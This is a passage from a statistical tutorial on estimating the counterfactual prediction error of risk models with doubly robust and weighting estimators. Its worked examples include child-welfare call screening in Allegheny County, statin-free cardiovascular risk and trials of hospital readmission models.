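$$E\big[(Y^a - \hat\nu(V))^2\big].$$

Two easier quantities often take its place. One is the error against observed outcomes, $E[(Y-\hat\nu(V))^2]$, which includes every test case under whatever decision it happened to receive. The other is the error among selected cases, $E[(Y-\hat\nu(V))^2 \mid A=a]$. In the running example, the three errors favor three different predictions:

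| Prediction for every family | Observed outcomes, all families | Screened-out families only | Counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (risk under past practice) | **0.1539** | 0.2097 | 0.2841 |
| 0.28 (treatment-conditional regression) | 0.1620 | **0.2016** | 0.2544 |
| 0.40 (the target $\nu$) | 0.1980 | 0.2160 | **0.2400** |

A county that tests its models on everyone's recorded outcomes would do even worse than one that tests them on screened-out families, because it would choose 0.19 instead of 0.28.

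### Three estimators

The error regression $\eta(v,z)$ is the model's mean loss among cases with $V=v$ and $Z=z$ under decision $a$. The steps that identified $\nu$ in the first section also work for the loss:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E\big[(Y^a-\hat\nu(V))^2\big] &= E[\eta(V,Z)] && \text{(iterated expectation)} \\
\eta(v,z) &= E\big[(Y-\hat\nu(V))^2 \mid V=v, Z=z, A=a\big] && \text{(exchangeability, consistency)} \\
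E[\eta(V,Z)] &= E\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}}{\pi(V,Z)}\,(Y-\hat\nu(V))^2\right] && \text{(weighting identity)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Write $\ell_i = (Y_i - \hat\nu(V_i))^2$ for the loss on test case $i$. With $n$ test cases, the estimators are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{error regression:} \quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\eta(V_i,Z_i) \\
\text{weighting:} \quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}}{\hat\pi(V_i,Z_i)}\,\ell_i \\
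\text{doubly robust:} \quad & \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\phi_i, \qquad \hat\phi_i = \hat\eta(V_i,Z_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A_i=a\}}{\hat\pi(V_i,Z_i)}\big(\ell_i - \hat\eta(V_i,Z_i)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

For the prediction 0.28, the mean loss is 0.1664 for mild calls and 0.3424 for grave ones. Averaging over the 500 calls of each kind gives 0.2544. Weighting gives the same number, since the 400 screened-out mild calls contribute $400 \times 0.1664 \times 1.25 = 83.2$ and the 100 screened-out grave calls contribute $100 \times 0.3424 \times 5 = 171.2$, for a total of 254.4 over 1,000 calls.

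None of this assumes that $\hat\nu$ is a good model. Boyer and colleagues stress this because it lets an analyst test a badly specified model, a vendor's secret score or a single blood marker in the same way. The test cases must not have been used to train the model, and their records must include $Z$ and the decision, even if the model uses neither. The analyst should also fit the nuisance functions to the test data, because the decision-makers there may have behaved differently from those in the training data.

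For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst doesn't have to model the loss directly. Since $Y^2 = Y$, expanding the square gives

$$\hat\eta = \hat\nu^2 + (1-2\hat\nu)\,\hat\mu, \qquad \hat\phi = \hat\nu^2 + (1-2\hat\nu)\,\hat\psi,$$

where $\hat\psi$ is the doubly robust pseudo-outcome from earlier. One set of pseudo-outcomes for the test cases is therefore enough to evaluate any number of models.

The bias also has the same form as before, $E[(\pi/\hat\pi - 1)(\eta - \hat\eta)]$. The next table uses the same wrong estimates for grave calls as earlier, $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ and $\hat\pi(1) = 0.25$.

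| Estimator | Error of 0.28 | Error of 0.40 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.2544 | 0.2400 | 0.0144 |
| Error regression, wrong $\hat\mu$ | 0.2324 | 0.2300 | 0.0024 |
| Weighting, wrong $\hat\pi$ | 0.2202 | 0.2120 | 0.0082 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 0.2500 | 0.2380 | 0.0120 |

Error regression barely distinguishes the two models because it ranks them by how close their predictions are to the evaluator's own $\hat\mu$, which averages 0.35 here. If $\hat\mu(1)$ were 0.45, the average would be 0.325 and error regression would rank the wrong prediction first. It would also rank a plug-in model built from the same $\hat\mu$ above all others, whether or not $\hat\mu$ was right. The doubly robust estimator reduces this circularity by using observed losses to correct for errors in $\hat\mu$, but the correction is reliable only if the propensities are reasonably accurate.

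### Error rates, precision and calibration

Agencies often care more about whom a tool flags than about its squared error. Let $S=1$ if the tool flags a case as high-risk. The counterfactual true positive rate is $P(S=1 \mid Y^a=1)$, the share flagged among cases that would have the outcome under $a$. The false positive rate is $P(S=1 \mid Y^a=0)$, and precision is $P(Y^a=1 \mid S=1)$.

In the running example, suppose a rule flags every call with a grave allegation. If all the calls were screened out, 400 families would come back, and the rule flags 300 of them.

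| Measure | Observed outcomes, all families | Screened-out families only | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Precision | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rule looks barely better than a coin toss when judged against observed outcomes, because investigations prevented most of the referrals that the rule would have predicted correctly. Computing precision on the screened-out families gives the right value, but only because the rule depends on nothing except the one confounder.

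In their 2020 paper, Coston and colleagues derive doubly robust estimators for all three measures. Each one puts $\hat\psi$ where $Y^a$ would go:

$$
\text{TPR} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\hat\psi_i}{\sum_i \hat\psi_i}, \qquad
\text{FPR} = \frac{\sum_i S_i(1-\hat\psi_i)}{\sum_i (1-\hat\psi_i)}, \qquad
\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i S_i\hat\psi_i}{\sum_i S_i}.
$$

Calibration works similarly. Among cases with scores between, say, 0.3 and 0.4, the average $\hat\psi$ should be close to the average score. Each bin needs a fairly large number of cases, because a few extreme pseudo-outcomes can otherwise push the estimated risk below 0 or above 1.

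Other papers have developed these estimators for related problems. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) gives doubly robust estimators of subgroup false positive and false negative rates, but prefers weighting because the decision is often much easier to model than the outcome. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (2022) estimates true and false positive rates at every threshold when a model is applied to a new population whose outcomes are missing.

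Comparisons between groups can be badly wrong when they use observed outcomes. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, imagine a school that gives tutors to 60% of the minority students who would fail without one, and to 40% of such students in the majority. A tool flags 80% of recorded failures and 10% of recorded passes in both groups, so it looks fair. But if tutoring always works, the tutored students are recorded as passes. By our calculation, the tool then flags 38% of the minority students who would fail without a tutor, against 52% in the majority.

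### The area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random case with the outcome has a higher score than a random case without it. The counterfactual version is

$$P\big(\hat\nu(V_i) > \hat\nu(V_j) \mid Y^a_i = 1,\; Y^a_j = 0\big).$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) compares pairs of cases, so its estimators weight pairs. The regression estimator gives each pair the weight $\hat\mu_i(1-\hat\mu_j)$ and calculates the weighted share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. The weighting estimator uses only pairs where both cases received $a$, the first had the outcome and the second did not, and gives each pair the weight $1/(\hat\pi_i\hat\pi_j)$. Because this multiplies the two cases' weights, extreme propensities are more of a problem than for squared error. In the running example, a pair of grave calls has weight 25 and a pair of mild ones about 1.6.

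Boyer and colleagues derive both forms and leave doubly robust versions of the AUC and the calibration curve to future work. However, their results include a doubly robust AUC, and Coston and colleagues had already published a doubly robust version for calibration. A natural choice for the AUC is to weight each pair by $\hat\psi_i(1-\hat\psi_j)$. Because different cases are independent, this weight has the right mean if either nuisance function is correct, provided the functions are fitted on other data. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) proves that doubly robust estimators of sensitivity (the true positive rate) and AUC are consistent in the related problem of moving a model to a target population.

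### Choosing a model by its counterfactual error

Most analysts choose models and tuning settings by cross-validation, which compares the candidates' errors on held-out folds. Boyer and colleagues recommend estimating the counterfactual error in each fold instead of the usual error. Otherwise, a county could fit every candidate model with the right corrections and still pick the one that best predicts the outcomes of screened-out families.

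With squared loss and a yes-or-no outcome, the error score can be rewritten as

$$\hat\phi = (\hat\psi - \hat\nu)^2 + \hat\psi - \hat\psi^2.$$

The last two terms don't involve the model, so ordinary cross-validation on the pseudo-outcomes ranks the candidates in the same order but doesn't give the right level of error. In the example, the correct prediction of 0.40 has an average $(\hat\psi-\hat\nu)^2$ of 0.74, but its counterfactual error is 0.24. An analyst who has compared many candidates should estimate the selected model's error on new cases, since the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually too low.

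The table shows how much difference this makes in a simulation by Boyer and colleagues. The treatment lowers a numerical outcome by 3, and about half of the cases receive it. The models are supposed to predict outcomes without the treatment. Boyer and colleagues fitted straight lines, with and without weights, and curves of the correct form. The errors are averages over 10,000 runs, each with 500 test cases.

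| Model | Error against observed outcomes | Weighted estimate | True counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct form, ignores treatment | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Correct form, weighted | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Straight line, ignores treatment | 16.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Straight line, weighted | 19.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

In both pairs, the worse model has the lower error against observed outcomes. The weighted model of the correct form has no error under the decision beyond the noise of 1. But it misses every treated case by 3, which adds $9 \times 0.5 = 4.5$ to its error against observed outcomes.

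The predictors in this simulation included every confounder, so testing on the untreated cases alone would also have picked the model with the correct form. The first table shows that this shortcut fails under runtime confounding.

### When the nuisance models are wrong

The weighted estimates in that simulation used a correct propensity model. In a second simulation, with a binary outcome, Boyer and colleagues deliberately misspecified the nuisance models by leaving out squared terms. The model under evaluation was also misspecified. Its true counterfactual error was 0.211, and its error against observed outcomes averaged 0.207.

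| Nuisance models | Error regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Wrong propensity | 0.212 | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Wrong outcome regression | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Flexible curves for both | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.211 |

The doubly robust averages are all very close to the truth. Boyer and colleagues report that every estimator was biased when both models were wrong, but give no figures for that case.

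Averages over 10,000 runs don't show how much the estimates vary from run to run. Even with correct nuisance models, the doubly robust estimate's typical error in a single run was about twice that of the naive estimate, which was slightly biased but much steadier. We calculate that it would take about nine times as many cases for the naive estimate to lose this advantage. When the outcome regression was wrong, the doubly robust estimate varied about 20% more than the estimate that used weighting alone.

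The correction mattered more for the AUC. The naive estimate averaged 0.742, while the true value was 0.784. This bias was large enough that the doubly robust estimate had the smaller typical error even in this small sample.

### Cardiovascular risk without statins

Boyer and colleagues then compared two real models of ten-year cardiovascular risk without statins, using data from an American cohort study. Of its 6,814 participants, 4,149 met the criteria, and 288 of these had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. Both models were logistic regressions on the same eight predictors. The first did not account for whether people started statins during follow-up. The second weighted people by the inverse of their probability of staying off statins.

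| Estimator of squared error | Model ignoring statins | Weighted model |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Error regression | 0.086 | 0.085 |
| Weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 |

All three counterfactual estimates reverse the naive ranking, but the evidence for the reversal is weaker than this agreement suggests. The two models' doubly robust estimates differ by only 0.003, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.005. Both estimates use the same test patients, so the estimated difference may be more precise than those standard errors suggest, but Boyer and colleagues don't report a standard error for it.

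The error levels are more informative. The naive figures clearly understate both models' error in predicting untreated risk. The three counterfactual estimates also differ, ranging from 0.086 to 0.109 for the first model. They should agree apart from chance if both nuisance models are right, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one is wrong. More studies could compute all three as a simple check.

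In the paper's text, the AUCs without statins are 3% to 10% lower than the naive ones, but in its table they are higher. For example, the weighted model has an AUC of 0.751 without statins and a naive AUC of 0.708.

### Testing risk scores for child-welfare calls

Coston and colleagues (2020) tested two models on observed outcomes, on selected cases and with doubly robust scores, then compared the tests. The "observational" model predicted recorded outcomes regardless of the decision, and the "counterfactual" model learned only from cases without the intervention.

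They began with 100,000 simulated cases whose potential outcomes they knew. The intervention cut risk by 90%, and 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. The observational model looked better when tested on observed outcomes, but the counterfactual model was in fact better. The curves from the doubly robust test came closest to the true ones. Logistic regression was the correct form for both nuisance functions, so this part of the study couldn't show how well the test works when either form is wrong.

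They then used Allegheny County call records, with the same decision and outcome as in the running example. The three tests gave three different verdicts:

- Against observed outcomes, the observational model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the counterfactual model seemed to overestimate risk.
- On screened-out families, the two models performed about equally well.
- With doubly robust scores, the counterfactual model ranked families better and was well calibrated, while the observational model underestimated risk.

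The counterfactual model was poorly calibrated across racial groups when tested against observed outcomes, but well calibrated in the doubly robust test. Coston and colleagues attribute the difference to investigations, which were more common for Black families and reduced their later referrals.

The doubly robust test was somewhat circular because it used the counterfactual model's own score as its outcome regression. If that model was wrong about investigated families, the test could detect the error only through the weighted residuals of screened-out families, and it would have missed the error if the propensity model was poor.

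Coston and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that didn't depend on the estimated scores. Social workers decide in turn whether to investigate a family, whether to offer services and whether to remove a child from the home. If the workers judge risk well, families that reach the later stages should have higher risk scores. The counterfactual model's scores followed this pattern, but the observational model rated more cases as high-risk in the screened-out group, whose families were not investigated, than in any other.

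At the current screen-in rate of about half of all calls, the observational model would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which a child was later removed from the home, compared with 27% for the counterfactual model. For predicting removal, the AUC was 0.48 for the observational model, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.62 for the counterfactual model. These checks assume that social workers' judgments track risk, and removal is a different outcome from a new referral. Still, the results agree with the doubly robust test and contradict the test on observed outcomes.

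### Decisions that vary over time

So far each case has received one decision at one moment, but a patient can also stay off a drug for two years and then start taking it. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, extend the weighting approach to such data. To test predictions of risk without treatment, they follow each patient only until treatment starts, which is called artificial censoring. They weight each remaining patient by the inverse of the probability of having stayed untreated so far, given the patient's changing health.

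The probabilities multiply from visit to visit, so a patient with an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of ten visits has a weight of about 9. Keogh and Van Geloven therefore advise testing only strategies that a fairly large group of patients followed.

They adapt calibration plots, the AUC, the Brier score (squared error for yes-or-no outcomes) and the c-index (how often the patient with the higher predicted risk has the event first) to these weighted data. The usual alternative is to test only on the patients who followed the strategy. In simulations with a correct model of untreated risk, this alternative wrongly indicated poor calibration and overstated the c-index. On average, it even made the model look worse than giving everybody the same risk. The weighted measures were accurate in these simulations. When the simulations violated the method's assumptions, the weighted measures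 were biased too, but less than the usual alternative in 58 of 64 comparisons.

Keogh and Van Geloven also applied the method to 43,190 Americans waiting for a liver. The outcome was death or removal from the waiting list because of worsening health within three years. Average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Both sets of predictions were about right on average, but the c-index was 0.749 without a transplant and 0.561 with one. The predictions therefore separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients fairly well without a transplant, but barely did so with one. A single overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference, which matters for deciding who gets an organ.

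Doubly robust versions for such data would require a model of how patients' health develops over time, and Keogh and Van Geloven leave them to future work. For one-off decisions, the R package ipeval computes weighted versions of the AUC, the Brier score and calibration measures.

Another approach changes the outcomes instead of weighting the patients. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment* (2021) uses the 25% risk reduction found in trials to calculate when statin users would have had an event without statins. Standard accuracy measures then apply to all patients. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) also evaluates its predictions against calculated event times. The method avoids large weights and needs no propensity model for the evaluation. But it depends on the assumed treatment effect, and a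 25% reduction will be wrong for some patients even if it is right on average.

### Using data from randomised trials

Weighting is impossible if a fixed rule determines every decision. For example, hospitals often offer follow-up care to all patients who score above 10 on the LACE index, a measure of readmission risk. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider hospitals that temporarily replace such a rule with a randomised trial. The control group then represents all the patients, so a model's AUC in the control group is an unbiased estimate of its AUC without the intervention.

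But this ignores the treated patients. Averaging the AUCs of the two groups is biased because treatment changes who has the outcome. Chen and colleagues show that the average can favor the wrong model if that model's scores are more strongly correlated with the treatment effect.

Their own method, nuisance parameter weighting, averages the control group's AUC with a corrected AUC for the treated group. The correction combines two estimates. The first weights each treated patient by their estimated risk without treatment and doesn't use their outcome. The second uses the treated patients' outcomes, adjusted for the estimated treatment effect. The result is unbiased only if the estimates of risk and treatment effect are unbiased.

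Chen and colleagues tested the method on a trial with 1,518 patients, some of whom received phone calls after leaving a Michigan hospital. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the records company Epic predicted readmission better than LACE. An analysis using only controls needed over 1,000 patients, 423 of them controls, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while the method needed only 200 patients.

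This fivefold saving seems too large to be explained by better use of the data. If nobody in the trial had received a call, every patient would have been a control, and the standard analysis would still have needed about 423 of them. The new method needed fewer than half as many patients, even though most of them had received calls. The extra power probably comes from the models of risk and effect, which smooth out noise but can also introduce bias. The biased simple average also needed only about 500 patients, so high power in this test doesn't guarantee accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the method would find an improvement in this trial if there were none.

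A doubly robust estimate is a safer way to use the treated patients. Because the trial's designers know the propensity, the estimated squared error is unbiased even if $\hat\eta$ is poor, as long as $\hat\eta$ is fitted on other patients. But the possible gain is smaller. With 58% of patients treated, even a perfect $\hat\eta$ could reduce the required sample by a factor of at most $1/0.42$, or about 2.4.

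## Confidence intervals for the prediction error

In the Allegheny County experiment, one model had an estimated error of 0.249 and another 0.290. To compare them, we need to know how much these estimates would change with a different sample of test cases. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Its coverage is the share of samples in which it actually does.

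### Algorithm 5

Coston and colleagues give the procedure for already trained models in their Algorithm 5. It requires test cases that were not used in training.

1. Divide the $n$ test cases at random into two halves.
2. On the first half, regress $\mathbf{1}\{A=a\}$ on $V$ and $Z$ to get $\hat\pi$. For each model, regress its squared error on $V$ and $Z$ among the cases that received $a$, to get $\hat\eta$.
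3. Use these functions to compute the error score $\hat\phi$ for every case in the second half, whatever decision it received.
4. Swap the halves and repeat, so that every case has one score per model.
5. For each model, report

$$\bar\phi \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat\phi)}{n}}.$$

All the models share one propensity estimate per half, so testing an extra model requires only two more error regressions. Both nuisance functions come from the same half, because the interval doesn't need the extra split used in the three-part scheme for learning $\nu$.

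This example uses 2,000 families like those in the running example and assumes that the county knows the true nuisance functions. For a yes-or-no outcome and a constant prediction $c$, the error score is $c^2 + (1-2c)\psi$, where the pseudo-outcome $\psi$ has variance 0.74. The score's standard deviation is therefore $|1-2c|\sqrt{0.74}$. The results below are for the case where the estimates equal the true values.

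| Quantity | Estimate | Standard deviation of the scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the prediction 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0.172 | ± 0.0075 |
| Error of the prediction 0.28 | 0.2544 | 0.379 | ± 0.0166 |
| Difference | 0.0144 | 0.206 | ± 0.0090 |

If the county knew $Y^a$ for every family, the second interval would be ± 0.0094, so the missing outcomes make it about 1.8 times as wide.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

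The interval for the difference between the models runs from 0.0054 to 0.0234. It excludes zero, which is evidence that the models differ, even though the first two intervals in the table overlap between 0.2378 and 0.2475.

That interval is computed by subtracting one model's error score from the other's for each family, then taking the mean and standard error of the differences. Pairing the scores this way gives a narrower interval because both models are scored on the same families. A sample with unusually many new referrals raises both estimated errors, and the subtraction removes most of that shared variation. Treating the two estimates as independent would give $0.0144 \pm 0.0182$, which includes zero. We calculate that the paired interval can exclude zero with about 800 families, while the separate intervals overlap until the sample reaches about 5,600.

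The example exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because all the families have the same history and so the two models' scores are perfectly correlated. Real scores are less correlated, but models trained on the same records tend to make similar mistakes.

The paired interval can't be computed from the separate standard errors alone. Suppose a table gives two models' errors, which differ by 0.003, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.005. The standard error of the difference could be anything from 0.001 to 0.011, depending on the correlation between the two error estimates, so the reader can't tell whether the difference is real.

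Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, derive doubly robust intervals for a similar comparison. They compare how well classifiers that can abstain would do if they had to make a prediction for every input. Each classifier abstains on different inputs, so the analyst needs a separate propensity for each. The county needs only one, because an investigation hides the same outcome whichever model is being evaluated.

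### What has to be true

The error of the estimate has three parts:

$$\bar\phi - E\big[(Y^a-\hat\nu(V))^2\big] = \text{sampling error} + \text{noise from estimating the scores} + \text{bias}.$$

The sampling error is the error that would remain if we knew the true $\pi$ and $\eta$. By the central limit theorem, it is roughly normal with variance $\mathrm{Var}(\phi)/n$. The interval accounts only for this part of the error, so the other two parts must be small compared with $1/\sqrt n$, which requires five assumptions.

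The first is that the model is fixed before testing. Suppose instead that the county knows every outcome and fits a linear model with 100 coefficients to the same 2,000 families. Mallows's $C_p$, a standard correction, estimates the optimism of the training error as $2p\sigma^2/n$ for $p$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.24$ this is 0.024, three times the half-width of the narrower interval above.

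Choe and colleagues point to another danger of testing on training data. A classifier trained on the test labels could decline to answer for exactly those inputs it would get wrong, which would make its remaining answers look too good. Testing on fresh data prevents this and guarantees exchangeability in their problem, but not in the county's, because screeners may act on things they don't record.

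The second premise is cross-fitting. Without it, a fully grown tree can reproduce the outcomes of the screened-out families and predict 0 or 1 for everyone else, which makes all the residuals zero. The pseudo-outcomes then look like real outcomes, with a variance of 0.24 instead of 0.74. The reported standard error is at most 57% of the correct one, so a nominal 95% interval covers the true error at most about 74% of the time, even if the estimate is unbiased.

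The third premise is that the weights are bounded. Poor overlap usually makes an interval wide, but extremely poor overlap can make it misleadingly narrow. Suppose screeners had screened out only one grave call in 1,000. With 1,000 grave calls in the test set, there is a 37% chance that none was screened out. In that case, the error regression has to extrapolate from mild calls, and there are no residuals from grave calls to correct it. If it implies a risk of 0.5 for grave calls instead of 0.6, the reported error of the prediction 0.28 is $0.2324 \pm 0.0067$. The true error, 0.2544, is far outside this interval.

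The fourth premise concerns the bias, which is the average of $(\pi/\hat\pi - 1)(\eta - \hat\eta)$. With the two mistakes from earlier sections, $\hat\mu(1) = 0.5$ and $\hat\pi(1) = 0.25$, the estimated error of 0.28 centers on 0.2500 instead of 0.2544. With 2,000 families, the bias is about 0.6 standard errors, and the interval still covers the true value 91% of the time. With 50,000 families and the same mistakes, it is three standard errors, and coverage falls below 14%. More test cases lower the coverage unless the nuisance estimates improve quickly enough.

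Coston and colleagues require both nuisance errors to shrink at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. At exactly that rate, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias remains a constant fraction of the standard error. The product has to shrink slightly faster for the confidence intervals to have correct coverage.

This requirement is stricter than the one for learning $\nu$, as it is for any single average. In the county with eight confounders, the doubly robust method learns $\nu$ as fast as the oracle, but if $\eta$ is as smooth as $\mu$, the product of the nuisance errors shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$, so the bound on the bias grows relative to the standard error. The county could therefore have a good model but be unable to trust the confidence interval for its prediction error.

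The last premise is that cases are independent, which fails for siblings and is the subject of a later subsection.

### When only one nuisance function is right

A doubly robust estimate converges to the true error if either nuisance function is right, but the interval can still have the wrong coverage. Two variations on the example show how this can happen.

In the first case, the county estimates the propensity correctly from the observed shares of screen-outs but sets $\hat\eta$ to zero. The reported interval for the prediction 0.28 is ± 0.027, although ± 0.017 would be wide enough. Estimating the propensity corrects for chance imbalances in who was screened out, which makes the prediction more precise, but the standard formula does not account for this gain.

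In the second, the county estimates the error regression correctly within each allegation group but leaves the allegation out of the propensity model. Since half of all families were screened out, $\hat\pi$ is 0.5 for everyone. The estimate still centers on the right value, but the reported interval is ± 0.012 and covers that value only about 85% of the time. The formula leaves out the noise in $\hat\eta$, which no longer cancels. Adding test cases doesn't improve the coverage, because the reported and correct widths shrink at the same rate.

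These nuisance models have only two parameters each, so the correct one converges quickly. The problem is more serious with flexible methods, whose errors usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. If the estimate of one nuisance function stays wrong, the bias shrinks only as fast as the error in the other, and coverage can fall towards zero as the sample grows.

Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone (2024), in *Doubly robust inference via calibration*, propose a confidence interval for averages of this kind that is valid under weaker conditions. The standard interval requires the product of the two nuisance errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$. Their interval requires only one of the two errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, and the other nuisance estimate may converge arbitrarily slowly or to the wrong limit.

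The method takes the usual cross-fitted nuisance estimates and calibrates each with an isotonic regression, which replaces the fitted values with the best non-decreasing function of them. Cases with the same calibrated value then have residuals that average zero, so any part of the other nuisance estimate's error that depends only on that value cancels from the bias. The proof also needs a partial orthogonality condition, which roughly limits how correlated the remaining errors can be.

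If both functions are consistent, the usual standard error is valid after calibration, even if one converges slowly. If one may be inconsistent, van der Laan and colleagues use a bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the data. In the second variation above, the bootstrap should widen the interval to account for the noise in $\hat\eta$.

Earlier methods with similar guarantees, developed since 2014, repeatedly adjust the nuisance estimates and require extra regressions. They also usually assume that both estimates converge quickly, even if one converges to the wrong function. In tests on partly simulated benchmark data, calibration reduced bias and improved coverage compared with the standard method.

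Van der Laan (2026), in *Improved Debiased Machine Learning through Optimization and Calibration*, also states the requirement in terms of smoothness. With $d$ confounders, the smoother nuisance function needs smoothness above $d/2$, and the other can be rougher. In the county with eight confounders, smoothness 5 for one function and 2 for the other would be enough, but the standard interval would fail because the product of errors shrinks only like $n^{-0.44}$.

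The work on calibration concerns average outcomes and effects. The counterfactual error is also an average of a regression function, with the loss in place of the outcome, so the method should also work for the error of a fixed model. The method doesn't help if both nuisance functions are wrong.

In Boyer and colleagues' simulations with misspecified nuisance models, error regression generally had the smallest standard errors and weighting the largest. A short confidence interval is therefore a poor reason to choose error regression, whose bias depends only on $\hat\eta$.

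### How well the intervals cover in a simulation

Coston and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data with 200 predictors and 300 variables hidden at the time of use, 30 of which mattered. They trained each method once on 1,000 cases and measured the models' true errors on 10,000 cases with known $Y^a$. They then drew 100 test sets of 2,000 cases and computed the intervals on each.

| Model | True error | Intervals that covered it | Runs in which it had the lowest estimate |
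|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 77.53 | not reported | 5 |
| Plug-in | 74.12 | 93 of 100 | 14 |
| Doubly robust | 72.68 | 94 of 100 | 81 |

The intervals contained the prediction error in 94 of 100 runs. This is close to 95%, but 100 runs are too few to estimate the coverage precisely. If the true coverage were 95%, the count would have a standard deviation of about 2.2, and a count of 94 is compatible with a true coverage from about 87% to 98%.

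The "true" errors are also estimates. By our calculation, each has a standard error of about 1, which is not negligible compared with the standard error of at least 2.3 for a test set of 2,000. This imprecision alone could lower the measured coverage by one or two percentage points.

The doubly robust model came out ahead of the plug-in in 81% of the runs, although the two differ by only 1.44. This is evidence that comparing models on the same cases helps, because with independent estimates the doubly robust model would have come out ahead in only about two-thirds of the runs. But showing that two models differ is harder than ranking them correctly. If the estimated differences are roughly normal, a paired 95% interval would have excluded zero in only about one run in six.

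This one simulation, with linear relationships and good overlap, shows that the procedure can work as intended. It didn't test the conditions under which the procedure is expected to fail.

### Siblings in the Allegheny data

The Allegheny records cover about 2.3 children per call. Coston and colleagues kept siblings together when they separated the training and test sets, but the variance formula in Algorithm 5 assumes that the 50,000 test children are independent. The paper describes no adjustment for siblings and doesn't report whether they stayed together when the algorithm divided the test set into halves.

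Because siblings have so much in common, their error scores are probably very similar. The standard remedy is to add up the deviations within each family before squaring them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(\hat\phi_i - \bar\phi)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over families. If siblings had identical scores and every family had 2.3 children, this would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide. Families of unequal size, or with several calls, would widen them further.

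The main result would still hold. The interval would widen from about ± 0.003 to ± 0.005 for treatment-conditional regression, and from ± 0.0025 to ± 0.004 for the doubly robust model. The half-width for the difference between the two can't exceed the sum of their half-widths, about 0.009, and the estimated difference is 0.042. The gap of 0.001 between the plug-in and doubly robust models was too small to interpret even before this correction.

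### Learning and testing on the same records

A county with few records may not want to set aside a test set. For this situation, Coston and colleagues offer Algorithm 6, which trains and evaluates all three methods together. It divides the records into four parts, which have the following roles in the first round.

| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| 1 | Trains $\hat\mu$ and treatment-conditional regression |
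| 2 | Trains $\hat\pi$, the plug-in's final regression, treatment-conditional regression and the error regressions $\hat\eta$ |
| 3 | Trains the final regressions of all three methods |
| 4 | Supplies the error scores |

The roles rotate over four rounds, so every case gets an error score from models trained without it. The algorithm returns the average of each method's four models and reports the mean error score ± 1.96 standard errors, as before. It uses the same propensity estimate for learning and evaluation to save work.

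The reported error belongs to the four separate models, though, and not to the average that the county would use. For predictions $f_1,\dots,f_4$ with mean $\bar f$,

$$\frac14\sum_{j=1}^4 (Y^a - f_j)^2 = (Y^a-\bar f)^2 + \frac14\sum_{j=1}^4 (f_j-\bar f)^2.$$

The released model's error is therefore no larger than the average error of the four models. If the four predict 0.36, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.44 in the running example, their average error is 0.241, while the released prediction of 0.40 has an error of 0.240. The last term contains no outcomes, so the county could estimate it from the predictors of new cases and subtract it.

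The algorithm also has a flaw when applied to treatment-conditional regression. That model trains on the outcomes in part 2, and the algorithm then uses the same outcomes to learn the model's error regression, $\hat\eta$. If the model overfits, its losses on part 2 are too small, so $\hat\eta$ is too low. The residuals in part 4 can correct this, but only if the propensities are accurate. The other two methods avoid this problem because they don't train on the outcomes in part 2.

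The three methods' final regressions are also fit on different amounts of data: one part for the doubly robust method, two for the plug-in and three for treatment-conditional regression. The comparison therefore favors treatment-conditional regression more than it would if every method could use all the records.

Finally, the error scores aren't independent across rounds. A case in part 4 supplies a score in one round and helps train the models tested on other cases in the next three rounds. The same dependence arises in ordinary cross-validation, where statisticians have learned most of what they know about it.

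### What cross-validation estimates

Cross-validation trains a model on all but one part of the data, tests it on that part, and repeats this for each part. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2023), in *Cross-Validation*, show that for linear regression the result is better understood as an estimate of the average error over many training sets of the same size than as an estimate of the error of the final model, which is trained on all the data. Given the predictors, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's true error, so if a county's training set happens to produce a worse model than usual, cross-validation will not reveal it.

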